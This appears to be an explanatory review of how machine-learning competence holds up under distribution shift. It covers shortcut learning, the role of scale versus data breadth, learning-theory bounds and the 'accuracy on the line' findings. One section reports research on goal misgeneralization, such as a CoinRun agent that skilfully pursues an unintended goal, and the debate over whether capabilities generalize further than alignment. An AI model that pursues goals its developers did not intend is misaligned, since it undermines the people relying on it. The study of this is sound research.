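# Whether scale and broad pretraining make learned competence robust to distribution shift

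## Competence, goals and changed conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it processes in use. A model is a mathematical function with many internal settings, which a training procedure adjusts until the model's outputs fit a set of examples called the training data. An image classifier trains on labeled pictures, while a language model trains mostly on text and learns to predict how each passage continues. Developers then check the model on test data, which they hold back during training.

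Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, because the standard procedure is to split one collection at random. Researchers call such data in-distribution. A high score on them is good evidence that the model will do well on more data from that source, but weak evidence about how it will do on other data. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has its own scanners and patients, so its images are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a source not used in training. If the model does its task about as well on those images as on the test data, its competence is robust to the shift.

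Many current systems start with pretraining, a general first round of training on very large and varied data, before developers adapt them to particular tasks. Many people hope that the competence ever larger models acquire this way will hold up when conditions change. However, the pretraining data may already contain cases like those in the test, in which case conditions have changed less than they seem to have.

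### Four kinds of shift

Statisticians separate how often each sort of input occurs, written P(X), from how likely each answer is given the input, written P(Y|X). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines covariate shift as a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, in one common test of tumour detection, models learn from images of tissue slides from three hospitals and are then tested on slides from another. What counts as a tumour is the same everywhere, but hospitals stain and collect tissue differently. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) points out that features which helped on the original slides, such as traces of the staining method, may hurt accuracy on the new ones.

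In other cases, called subpopulation shift, every kind of input is familiar and only the proportions change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice. In one, a model has to identify land use in satellite images from several world regions. All the regions appear in the training data, yet accuracy was 55.3 percent on images from the Americas and 32.8 percent on images from Africa. If 90 percent of the images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, average accuracy would be about 53 percent. If the proportions were reversed, the same model would average about 35 percent. The test images also date from later years than the training images, so time may account for some of the errors. The ten datasets don't show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance dropped. They also list shifts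 that did no appreciable harm, including a change of location in object recognition for self-driving cars.

The relation between a cue and the answer can also change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that detected pneumonia on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise hospital systems, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could guess reasonably well by combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. Pneumonia looked the same on scans from a new hospital, but the token no longer carried the same information about how likely it was.

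Finally, a case may lie outside the range of the training data. Handling such cases correctly is called extrapolation, and it is harder than handling a new mixture of familiar material. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, trained simple neural networks on curves such as a quadratic. The networks followed the curve within the training range, but beyond it their predictions turned almost immediately into straight lines, so they missed a curve that kept bending.

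Real shifts often combine these kinds. In a widely used set of celebrity photographs, very few of the men are blond, and models trained to classify people as blond or not typically learn to use gender as a clue. Adding more blond men changes both the mix of groups and what gender indicates about hair. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) explains that a change in P(Y|X) may reflect a new causal mechanism, a shift in some hidden common cause, or a bias in how people selected the data. These causes can all produce the same statistical pattern but need different remedies.

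Researchers can partly separate a change in inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, which a fall in accuracy alone does not distinguish. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the atmosphere, tests models on new times, places and temperatures. It measures the change in inputs by how accurately a classifier can tell training inputs from test inputs, and the change in the relation by how much the error grows after correcting for the difference in inputs. For evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air, the corrected error grew markedly with new times and temperatures and less with new places.

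### Shortcuts

The pneumonia model had learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues give the simpler example of a classifier that labels cows correctly on grassland but fails to recognise a cow on a beach. Most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, so grass became a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the right answer without determining it. A network may also make the opposite error and label a lush hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

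A toy experiment in the same article shows why ordinary tests miss the problem. A small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions no longer matched. The intended rule, based on shape, fitted the training pictures, but so did rules based on position or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Learning algorithms tend to settle on whichever sufficient rule is easiest for them to find. The model's design also matters, since a convolutional network, which looks for the same patterns everywhere in an image, could not have used position.

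### Model size, data quantity and data breadth

"Scale" usually refers to the number of parameters (adjustable settings) in a model, the quantity of its training data, or the computation spent on training. These differ but tend to grow together. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) summarises the pattern that has made scale so attractive to developers, which is that a language model's prediction error falls as a power law in each. For a model with N parameters, for example, the error is roughly proportional to N raised to a fixed negative power.

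Breadth, the variety of conditions that the training data cover, differs from size. A million photographs of cows on grass make a large but narrow dataset. Xu and colleagues show the importance of breadth mathematically for a case in which the correct answer is a linear function of d input variables. An idealised, infinitely wide network can learn this function everywhere, even far outside the training range, from only 2d examples, provided that they include both directions along every axis. Ordinary networks made much larger errors outside the training range when their training data held one variable constant or confined some variables to one sign. More examples with the same restrictions would not supply the missing directions.

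Geirhos and colleagues likewise argued in 2020 that enlarging a dataset by some orders of magnitude does not remove opportunities for shortcuts. This was a judgement about datasets, and they did not measure today's pretrained models, whose data are usually far broader as well as larger. Because size and breadth usually increase together, finding that a "scaled-up" model copes better with a shift does not show why. The model may be bigger, or it may have seen more examples or more kinds of example. It may also be better at everything, so researchers speak of effective robustness only where accuracy on shifted data exceeds what accuracy on familiar data would predict.

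### Lost competence and misdirected competence

A system can also do badly in new conditions without having lost any skill. In *2-D Robustness*, Vladimir Mikulik (2019) proposed measuring robustness on two axes, capabilities and alignment, where alignment means the fit between the system's goal and the intended one. A system that fails on the capability axis breaks in a new situation, while one that fails only on the alignment axis still acts effectively, but towards a goal its makers did not want. On this view, more robustness is not always an improvement, because if a system has the wrong objective, people might prefer that it become confused rather than pursue it competently.

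Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still ran and jumped capably to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from capability failures, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

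CoinRun's test levels came from the same generator as the training levels and had the same sorts of hazard. Only the coin had moved, so the agent's running and jumping faced almost no distribution shift. The experiment shows that an agent can stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, but it does not show that skill survives difficult changes.

The game does, however, cleanly separate the number of training levels from their variety. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a replication, the agent trained on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the right, and still got a moved coin only 3.63 percentage points more often than a baseline agent, which got it 55.5 percent of the time. Even that small margin may reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved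 the result. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, varied the coin's position only within the last fifth of the level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere. A little of the right variety is not always enough, though. In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues also tried, the agent kept heading for the corner where its reward had usually been unless the reward's position had varied over quite a large region during training.

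Outside such games, the two failures are harder to tell apart. Langosco and colleagues concede this for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. A classifier that relies on grass to identify cows can be described as bad at recognising cows or as good at recognising grass. Studies of classifiers generally score answers against the intended task, so a missed cow counts as a loss of competence. Readers of *2-D Robustness* raised the same difficulty. One offered, as a clear case of failed capability, a robot whose reward is correctly specified but whose search is too weak to find a good plan in a new setting. The reader granted that one can always invent a goal under which the robot's clumsy behaviour counts as success, but thought this went too far, because people routinely distinguish incompetence from bad intent and researchers can probe a model with further training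 or different prompts.

Hägele and colleagues asked models the same questions many times and split their error into bias, a consistent tendency towards particular wrong outcomes, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the share of error due to variance rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one family of models, larger versions erred more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. High variance looks more like faltering competence than pursuit of a wrong goal. Low variance is less informative, because consistent errors can come from a shortcut as well as from a wrong goal. The tests were also not designed around distribution shift.

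Goal misgeneralization requires an agent to stay competent when conditions change. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes this requirement in its formal definition, under which the agent must remain robustly capable in the new conditions with respect to some goal other than the intended one. A remedy for lost competence can therefore make goal misgeneralization worse. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo and colleagues (2022) consider a system that plans with an internal model of how the world responds to its actions. If the system's standard for judging outcomes is skewed, a better internal model makes it more competent at planning towards the wrong end.

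Opposed arguments about advanced AI rest on assumptions about how well competence carries over to new conditions. Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards what people want. Soares assumes that some system will come to work very well far outside its training distribution. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues the reverse, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, models can learn human values from abundant text, and acting coherently over long periods in a complex and unpredictable world is harder. Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions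 about how closely people will supervise AI systems. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at the company Goodfire AI, agrees with Soares and states explicitly that a model that acts smart on its training data will usually stay fairly smart elsewhere, in part because a capable system notices when its answers do not work and corrects them. These essays argue from analogy, theory and general observation, and none measures how well competence holds up under a known change of conditions.

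## What theory predicts when test data differ from training data

Learning theory can guarantee that, with enough training examples, a rule's error on those examples is close to its error on new data from the same source. This guarantee does not apply when the source changes, and a new one needs an assumption that connects the old data with the new. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that if the new data contain inputs that could never occur in the old data, no guarantee is possible without further assumptions. Two rules can agree on every training input and give opposite answers on the unfamiliar ones.

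### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the guarantee that is still the usual starting point. They consider a learner that answers yes or no and picks a rule, h, from a fixed set, such as all the rules that a given network could compute. For every rule in the set,

error of h on new data ≤ error of h on old data + ½d + λ

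The error on the old data is easy to measure. The divergence d measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that affect how often rules in the set disagree. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and half of d is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on the old data and error on the new data that any single rule in the set achieves. If λ is large, no rule in the set does well on both, and training on the old data is unlikely to produce a good rule for the new.

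The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new inputs exceeds their rate on the old inputs by at most ½d. On the old inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

The theorem assumes that examples are independent draws from their source and that the set of rules has limited complexity. It does not assume that the correct answers stay the same, since λ accounts for any change in them. This generality can make the bound loose, because it must hold for every rule in the set and for the least favourable pair of rules.

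In practice the bound rarely gives a useful number. Computing λ takes labelled examples of the new data, and a developer with plenty of those could train on them instead. The divergence d is also hard to compute. Ben-David and colleagues approximated it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but this method can only underestimate d, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. They tested the theory on classifiers that separate positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, using clothing reviews as the new data. For classifiers trained on book or DVD reviews, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Training on more distant kinds of product still led to higher error, so the estimate was useful for ranking them.

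Theoretical bounds on test error are even less informative for neural networks. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published bounds and found that none of the papers behind them had computed its whole bound. They then tested four bounds on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, under favourable conditions in which every kind of test input also occurred in the training data and the correct answers did not change. All four bounds allowed an error above 100 percent, a limit that any classifier satisfies. A major cause was the allowance for the complexity of the rule set. In the classical bounds, this allowance grows with the number of parameters, so a larger network gets a weaker guarantee even if it performs better.

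Breitholtz and Johansson got some of the bounds below 100 percent by measuring how far each network had moved from its own state early in training, instead of from a random starting point. The resulting guarantee applies to an average over many slightly altered copies of a network, not to any single copy.

Later researchers have tried to improve the theory. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, argue that earlier bounds are loose partly because their definitions break down when training and test inputs do not overlap, and propose measures that can be estimated from samples. *ODD* (2025) estimates a classifier's error from unlabelled test examples, accounting for how much the training and test inputs overlap. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) still starts from a three-term bound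 but proposes a sharper standard. It considers learners that may decline to answer when they cannot certify that a rule will transfer.

The Ben-David bound is loose, but it distinguishes the effect of more data from the effect of broader data. More old data makes the estimate of the old error more precise but does not change d or λ. For conditions resembling the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that a learner with more than about 3,130 labelled examples of the new data should ignore the old data, even if the supply of old data were infinite. Broader data can reduce d. When training data come from several sources, d is the distance between the new data and the mixture, which can resemble the new data more closely than any one source does. However, a single rule then has to work on the whole mixture as well as on the new data, which can increase λ.

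### An example with two features

Suppose a model sorts pictures into two equally common classes. A core feature, such as an animal's shape, indicates the right class 90 percent of the time in both the training and test data. A spurious cue, such as the background, indicates the right class 95 percent of the time in the training data. Within each class, the two features indicate the wrong class independently of each other.

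The best predictor weighs each feature by its log-odds, the logarithm of the number of times it is right for each time it is wrong. The core feature is right nine times for each error and the cue nineteen times, so their weights are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln 19 = 2.94. The cue outweighs the core feature whenever the two conflict, so the predictor always follows the cue and scores 95 percent. Where the cue is uninformative, the predictor scores 50 percent, although the core feature alone would still give 90 percent.

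More data of the same kind would not help. A learner might rank the core feature higher by luck with a hundred examples, but with a million it would estimate both rates almost exactly and rely on the cue. A larger model would not help either, because following the cue is already the best any model can do on this training data.

If a third of the training examples come from places where the cue is uninformative, the cue's average reliability drops to 80 percent and its weight to ln 4 = 1.39. The core feature now outweighs it, and the predictor scores 90 percent everywhere. This switch happens once such examples make up more than a ninth of the data. The improvement comes from the breadth of the data, not its quantity, and accuracy on the original kind of data falls from 95 percent to 90. The example also assumes that nothing in a picture reveals which kind of place it came from. A model that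 could tell would use the cue in some places and the core feature in others, and might then choose wrongly in a third kind of place.

Applied to the original training data, the Ben-David bound gives little guidance on which rule to choose. The core feature and the cue disagree on 14 percent of the old inputs and 50 percent of the new ones, so ½d, the difference, is 36 points. The best joint rule follows the core feature and errs 10 percent of the time on each kind of data, so λ, the sum of the two error rates, is 20 points.

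| Rule | Error on old data | Bound on new error | True new error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 5% | 5 + 36 + 20 = 61% | 50% |
| Follow the core feature | 10% | 10 + 36 + 20 = 66% | 10% |

The bound is correct for both rules but ranks them in the wrong order, because the only term that differs between them is the error on old data. Broader training data barely improve the bound. With the mixed data, ½d falls to 24 percentage points and the bound for the rule that uses the core feature falls to 54 percent, while that rule's true error is 10 percent.

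The original training data contain every combination of core feature and cue, so the failure comes from bias in the dataset rather than a need to extrapolate. Here, the rule that is more accurate on familiar data is less accurate on shifted data, whereas in some simple models with Gaussian (bell-curve) data the two accuracies rise together. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression, where relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data. A developer who selects models by ordinary test scores will then tend to choose ones that rely on the shortcut.

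### Simple and easily available features

The predictor in the example at least identifies which feature is more reliable in the training data, but real networks may not. Training tends to produce simple rules, which researchers call "simplicity bias" and often cite to explain why networks do well on ordinary test data.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which they could define each feature's complexity exactly. They defined it as the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A simple feature needs only one piece, while a complex feature needs several because the two classes alternate in bands.

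In one experiment, the data contained one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and any one of them was enough for perfect accuracy. To find out which the networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples. Shuffling the simple feature lowered accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the complex ones had no effect. Four standard image networks were also tested on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, with a zero always beside a car and a one always beside a truck. They relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, when trained on the photographs alone, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy.

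A further test resembles the two-feature example with the reliabilities reversed. The simple feature predicted the label correctly 95 percent of the time and each complex feature did so every time, so an ideal predictor would have used a complex one. Small networks with one or two hidden layers used only the simple feature and scored about 95 percent on test data. With the simple feature removed, the same networks reached 100 percent using the others, so they were large enough and had enough data to learn them. Searching over training settings did not change the result. On related datasets, neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately perturbed inputs made the networks use the complex features.

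Shah and colleagues also proved that the bias occurs, but only for a network with one hidden layer, a particular random starting point and a stylised dataset with one simple feature, one complex feature and noise. Their explanation of failures in ordinary use also depends on the hypothesis that the spurious cues in real data tend to be the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such studies used partly artificial data because the field lacked a general definition of a feature. They provide a definition and establish the bias more thoroughly, again for networks with one hidden layer.

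Simplicity is one reason a network may pick up a feature easily. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, use the broader term "availability" for how easily a model can extract a feature from its input, as distinct from how well the feature predicts the label. They generated data from a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time and a less reliable shortcut, then made the shortcut more available by giving it larger values in the input. They defined bias as reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the best possible classifier. When the shortcut was available enough, networks relied on it more than on the core feature. The bias grew with the number of layers and was comparatively small in linear models, which only add up weighted inputs.

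The same study gives a formula for this trade-off in an idealised network. The network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's strength in the input and μ measures how far apart it sets the two classes. A core feature that is right 90 percent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85 percent of the time has a μ of 1.04. The shortcut therefore dominates once it is about 1.24 times as strong in the input as the core feature. The derivation assumes a very wide two-layer network, tightly clustered data and an approximation to the network's usual activation function.

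Hermann and colleagues also found the effect in photographs. They trained a standard image network to classify birds in Waterbirds, a dataset that pastes pictures of land and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. As the background became a better predictor of the bird, the network's errors on mismatched pictures rose more than an ideal classifier's would. Enlarging the bird reduced these errors, as did removing patches or colour from the background. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, showed the same pattern, so pretraining on that scale did not eliminate reliance on the background.

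Availability and reliability may be harder to separate than this account suggests. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut became more correlated with the correct label. The measure could also miss a shortcut that the network learned after another.

### Larger models and rare groups

Increasing a model's size could make it more or less likely to rely on a shortcut. A model is overparameterized when it has more than enough parameters to fit every training example perfectly. Such models usually have lower average error on test data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) looked instead at the group with the highest error. They used Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs in which few men are blond, and gave rare groups extra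 weight in training so that every group counted equally.

On the celebrity photographs, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6 percent. Widening the network lowered its average error but raised its worst-group error above 60 percent. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6 percent, while no model large enough to fit all the training data got below 42.4 percent.

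Sagawa and colleagues explain this by memorisation. In the two-feature example, the cue is wrong on 5 percent of the training examples and the core feature on 10 percent, and a model must memorise the examples its chosen feature gets wrong to fit the data perfectly. If training favours solutions that memorise less, a large model will follow the cue and memorise the exceptions, but memorising them does not help it with new ones. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions. Because they carry extra weight, following the cue would leave it with a high training error, so it learns the core feature. In the linear model the researchers analysed, the extra weight has no effect once the model can fit every example.

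Their theorem holds for a large linear classifier with many noise inputs, a nearly noise-free spurious feature and a majority group that makes up at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples. Under those conditions, the classifier's error on the worst group is at least two thirds, while a model without the noise inputs can keep it below one quarter. The direction of the effect depends on the data, and in simulations with groups of equal size, larger models did better on the worst group.

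This suggested discarding data, so the researchers removed examples at random from the larger groups of celebrity photographs until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4 percent of the collection. The composition of the data mattered far more than the quantity in this experiment. A large network trained on the remaining photographs had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, and its average error was about as low as that of the small network trained on the full collection.

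The harm from size depends on how the model is trained. It appeared when training gave rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that without such weights, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary, unweighted training on several kinds of vision and language network. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Larger pretrained models improved consistently on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) similarly reports that in a regression model with two groups, extra parameters generally improved or stabilised performance on the smaller group. Theory therefore predicts no single effect of model size, because the effect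 depends on the training method, the balance of groups and the noise in each feature.

### When a model could have learned the true rule

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, show that a large general model able to represent almost any rule can still fail to learn the right one from data. They assume a learner that picks the rule that fits its training data and takes the fewest bits to describe. When the test data come from the same source as the training data, greater generality does little to increase the number of examples such a learner needs. Making a finite set of possible rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the quantity that determines this number.

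The shortest rule that fits the training data may be the wrong one. Suppose the task is to recognise strings made of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training data contain every string of up to four digits. Only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings can be shorter than one that counts and compares, so a learner that prefers the shortest rule picks the list and rejects 000111. Adding longer strings to the training data, rather than repeating the short ones, would change this, because the list grows with each new string that qualifies while the general rule stays the same size.

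Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models that solve problems in steps. In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes all its steps into one growing text and can read all of it. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a separate, initially empty context and passes back only the answer. The chain-of-thought model is more general, since it can imitate the recursive one with modest overhead, but it also has access to irrelevant text that may happen to predict the answer. The researchers prove that if the full text allows a shorter rule than the subproblem alone does, a model that learns the shorter rule will answer some subproblem correctly in its training context but incorrectly when it appears alone.

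They tested this with small six-layer networks that evaluated nested arithmetic expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. The chain-of-thought and recursive models were both almost perfect on texts up to the training limit of 595 tokens (the units of text that a model processes). On texts 1.25 to 1.5 times that length, the chain-of-thought model scored 24.5 percent and the recursive model 99.3 percent. In another experiment's training data, the final answer always matched a value from an earlier step, so a model could simply copy it. The chain-of-thought model scored 100 percent on data with this match. On data without it, the model scored 7 percent, and 92.7 percent of its answers were the copied value. The recursive model, which had no access to that value, scored 87.3 percent.

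The theorem assumes the idealised shortest-rule learner, which ordinary training only approximates, and the experiments use synthetic arithmetic problems that divide cleanly into parts. Isolating subproblems also helps only when they resemble those in the training data. On texts more than five times as long as the training limit, where some subproblems were longer than any in training, the recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4 percent.

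## How accuracy on familiar data tracks accuracy on shifted data

Theory rarely gives a useful figure for how much accuracy a model will lose, so researchers have measured the loss by testing many models on the same pair of datasets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to create as little shift as possible by closely following the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals and paid online workers to select the ones that showed the intended object. The resulting 10,000 photographs make up the test set ImageNetV2.

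Models lost roughly 10 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, and the best one fell from 83 percent to 72. Their ranking, however, barely changed, and a straight line summarised the results well:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 ≈ 1.11 × accuracy on the original test − 20.2

A model with 60 percent accuracy on the original test would score about 46 percent on the new one, and a model with 80 percent would score about 69 percent. The slope of new accuracy against original accuracy was greater than one, so more accurate models lost less. On CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69.

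Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder for the models. Years of tuning models against the same test images does not seem to have caused the drop, because later models, which had been through more tuning, gained more on the new images than on the old ones. Chance could not explain it either, because with 10,000 images it would move a score by only about one point. To test their explanation, the researchers built three versions of the new set that differed in how often workers had selected each image as a good match for its label. With an average selection rate of 73 percent, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85 percent it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93 percent it was 2.1 points higher. The researchers had checked the labels in all three versions, so an apparently minor choice about which correctly labeled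 images to include moved accuracy by 14 points.

### Comparisons across hundreds of models

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, photographs of objects in varied scenes, video frames, and blurred or otherwise altered images. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, a straight line in plain percentages cannot hold everywhere, so they plotted the log-odds, or logit, of each accuracy a, ln(a / (1 − a)). They fitted a line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy for the 78 models trained in the standard way. On ImageNetV2, the line accounted for almost all of the variation in shifted accuracy (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit). On three other sets of natural images, r² was between 0.83 and 0.95.

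Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and several other tasks. They used a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 98 percent becomes about 2. They found that a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicts its accuracy on shifted data, a pattern now called "accuracy on the line".

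| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-generated objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Wildlife photographs, after ImageNet pretraining | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
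| Wildlife photographs only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Very little moved a model off the line. Neural networks fell on the same line as much older methods, such as one that labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied model size, training algorithm and training time, and trained models on random samples of 1 to 80 percent of the training set. All of these changes moved models along the same line. Taori and colleagues found much the same for 86 models that developers had designed or trained to be robust, for example by adding noise to the training pictures. Many of these models coped better with artificial changes to pictures, but most showed no extra robustness to natural ones.

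Pretraining on other data had mixed effects. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on data for each new task. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these networks were more accurate on both kinds of test data but stayed on the same line as networks without pretraining. On the wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which helps with photographs from a camera in a new place but not with satellite images, which are always taken from straight above. ImageNet models and CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images from the web, also departed from the CIFAR-10 line when they classified CIFAR-10 images without any training on them.

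*Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) describes how the rate at which two independently trained networks agree often follows the same line as their accuracy. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so developers can use it to estimate accuracy on shifted data they haven't labelled.

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues used the fitted line to put a number on effective robustness:

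ρ = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts

The line predicts a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Suppose the line for some shift is logit(shifted) = logit(familiar) − 1. Subtracting 1 from a logit divides the odds of a right answer by e, about 2.72.

| Familiar accuracy | Odds of a right answer | Predicted shifted accuracy | Gap in points |
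|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 59.5% | 20.5 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 76.8% | 13.2 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 87.5% | 7.5 |

The gap shrinks by almost two thirds between the top and bottom rows, although the shift divides every model's odds of a correct answer by the same number. A developer who reported only the gap could present the most accurate model as the most robust, even though all three have an effective robustness of zero. A fourth model that scored 80 percent on familiar data and 70 percent on shifted data, where the predicted score is 59.5 percent, would have an effective robustness of 70 − 59.5 = 10.5 points.

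That fourth model might still be a bad choice. Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a technique produces in a given model. If developers made the fourth model by applying a technique to the 90 percent model in the table, shifted accuracy fell from 76.8 percent to 70, so the technique's relative robustness is −6.8 points, even though the resulting model is well above the line. Similarly, on a test that scored models on the worst of several nearly identical video frames, models trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness but −8.5 points of relative robustness, because the training had made them less accurate overall.

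### Why models might fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple illustration. Suppose that each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill, and that the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two. If difficulties follow a bell curve, a model's accuracy on the probit scale is

(skill − average difficulty) / √(1 + variance of difficulty)

If the same images are hard for every model, a new test set changes the average and variance of image difficulty equally for all models. Accuracy on the new set is then a linear function of accuracy on the old one.

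Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, compared pairs of models drawn from 66 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate model correctly classifies most of the images that the less accurate one does. The less accurate model was right where the more accurate one was wrong on less than 9 percent of images for every pair, and on less than 5 percent for about three quarters of pairs.

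They proved that models ordered in this way must fall close to a line if the shift is moderate. They call a shift moderate if each pattern of right and wrong answers among any three models stays about as common as before, except when all three are right or all three are wrong. Between the original test and ImageNetV2, these patterns became at most 31 percent rarer or 38 percent more common, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

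Neither condition is enough alone. Mania and Sra describe three perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60, 70 and 80 percent, which a large shift could change to 50, 90 and 90 percent. They also describe three models with the same starting accuracies but independent errors. A shift no larger than the one to ImageNetV2 could change these accuracies to 65, 57 and 83 percent, putting the middle model 16 points below the line through the other two. For ordered models, the theorem limits the distance from the line to 5.5 points. On this account, the line depends partly on how similar the tested models are, and a model that made different mistakes from the rest could fall off it.

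Miller and colleagues explain the trend through the data instead. In their model, the inputs have d features and belong to two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of width σ around its own centre. A classifier draws a flat boundary between the clouds, and its accuracy on the probit scale is the distance from a class's centre to the boundary, divided by σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, then pushes the centres a distance β in a random direction. The new accuracy is

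probit(shifted) = (α/γ) × probit(familiar) + (β/γσ) × c

The quantity c measures how closely the random push lines up with the direction in which the classifier separates the classes. Two independently chosen directions are almost perpendicular when there are many dimensions, so c is typically around 1/√d. Because this is close to zero, the relationship reduces to a straight line with slope α/γ. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 90 percent accuracy on familiar data would score about 82 percent on shifted data.

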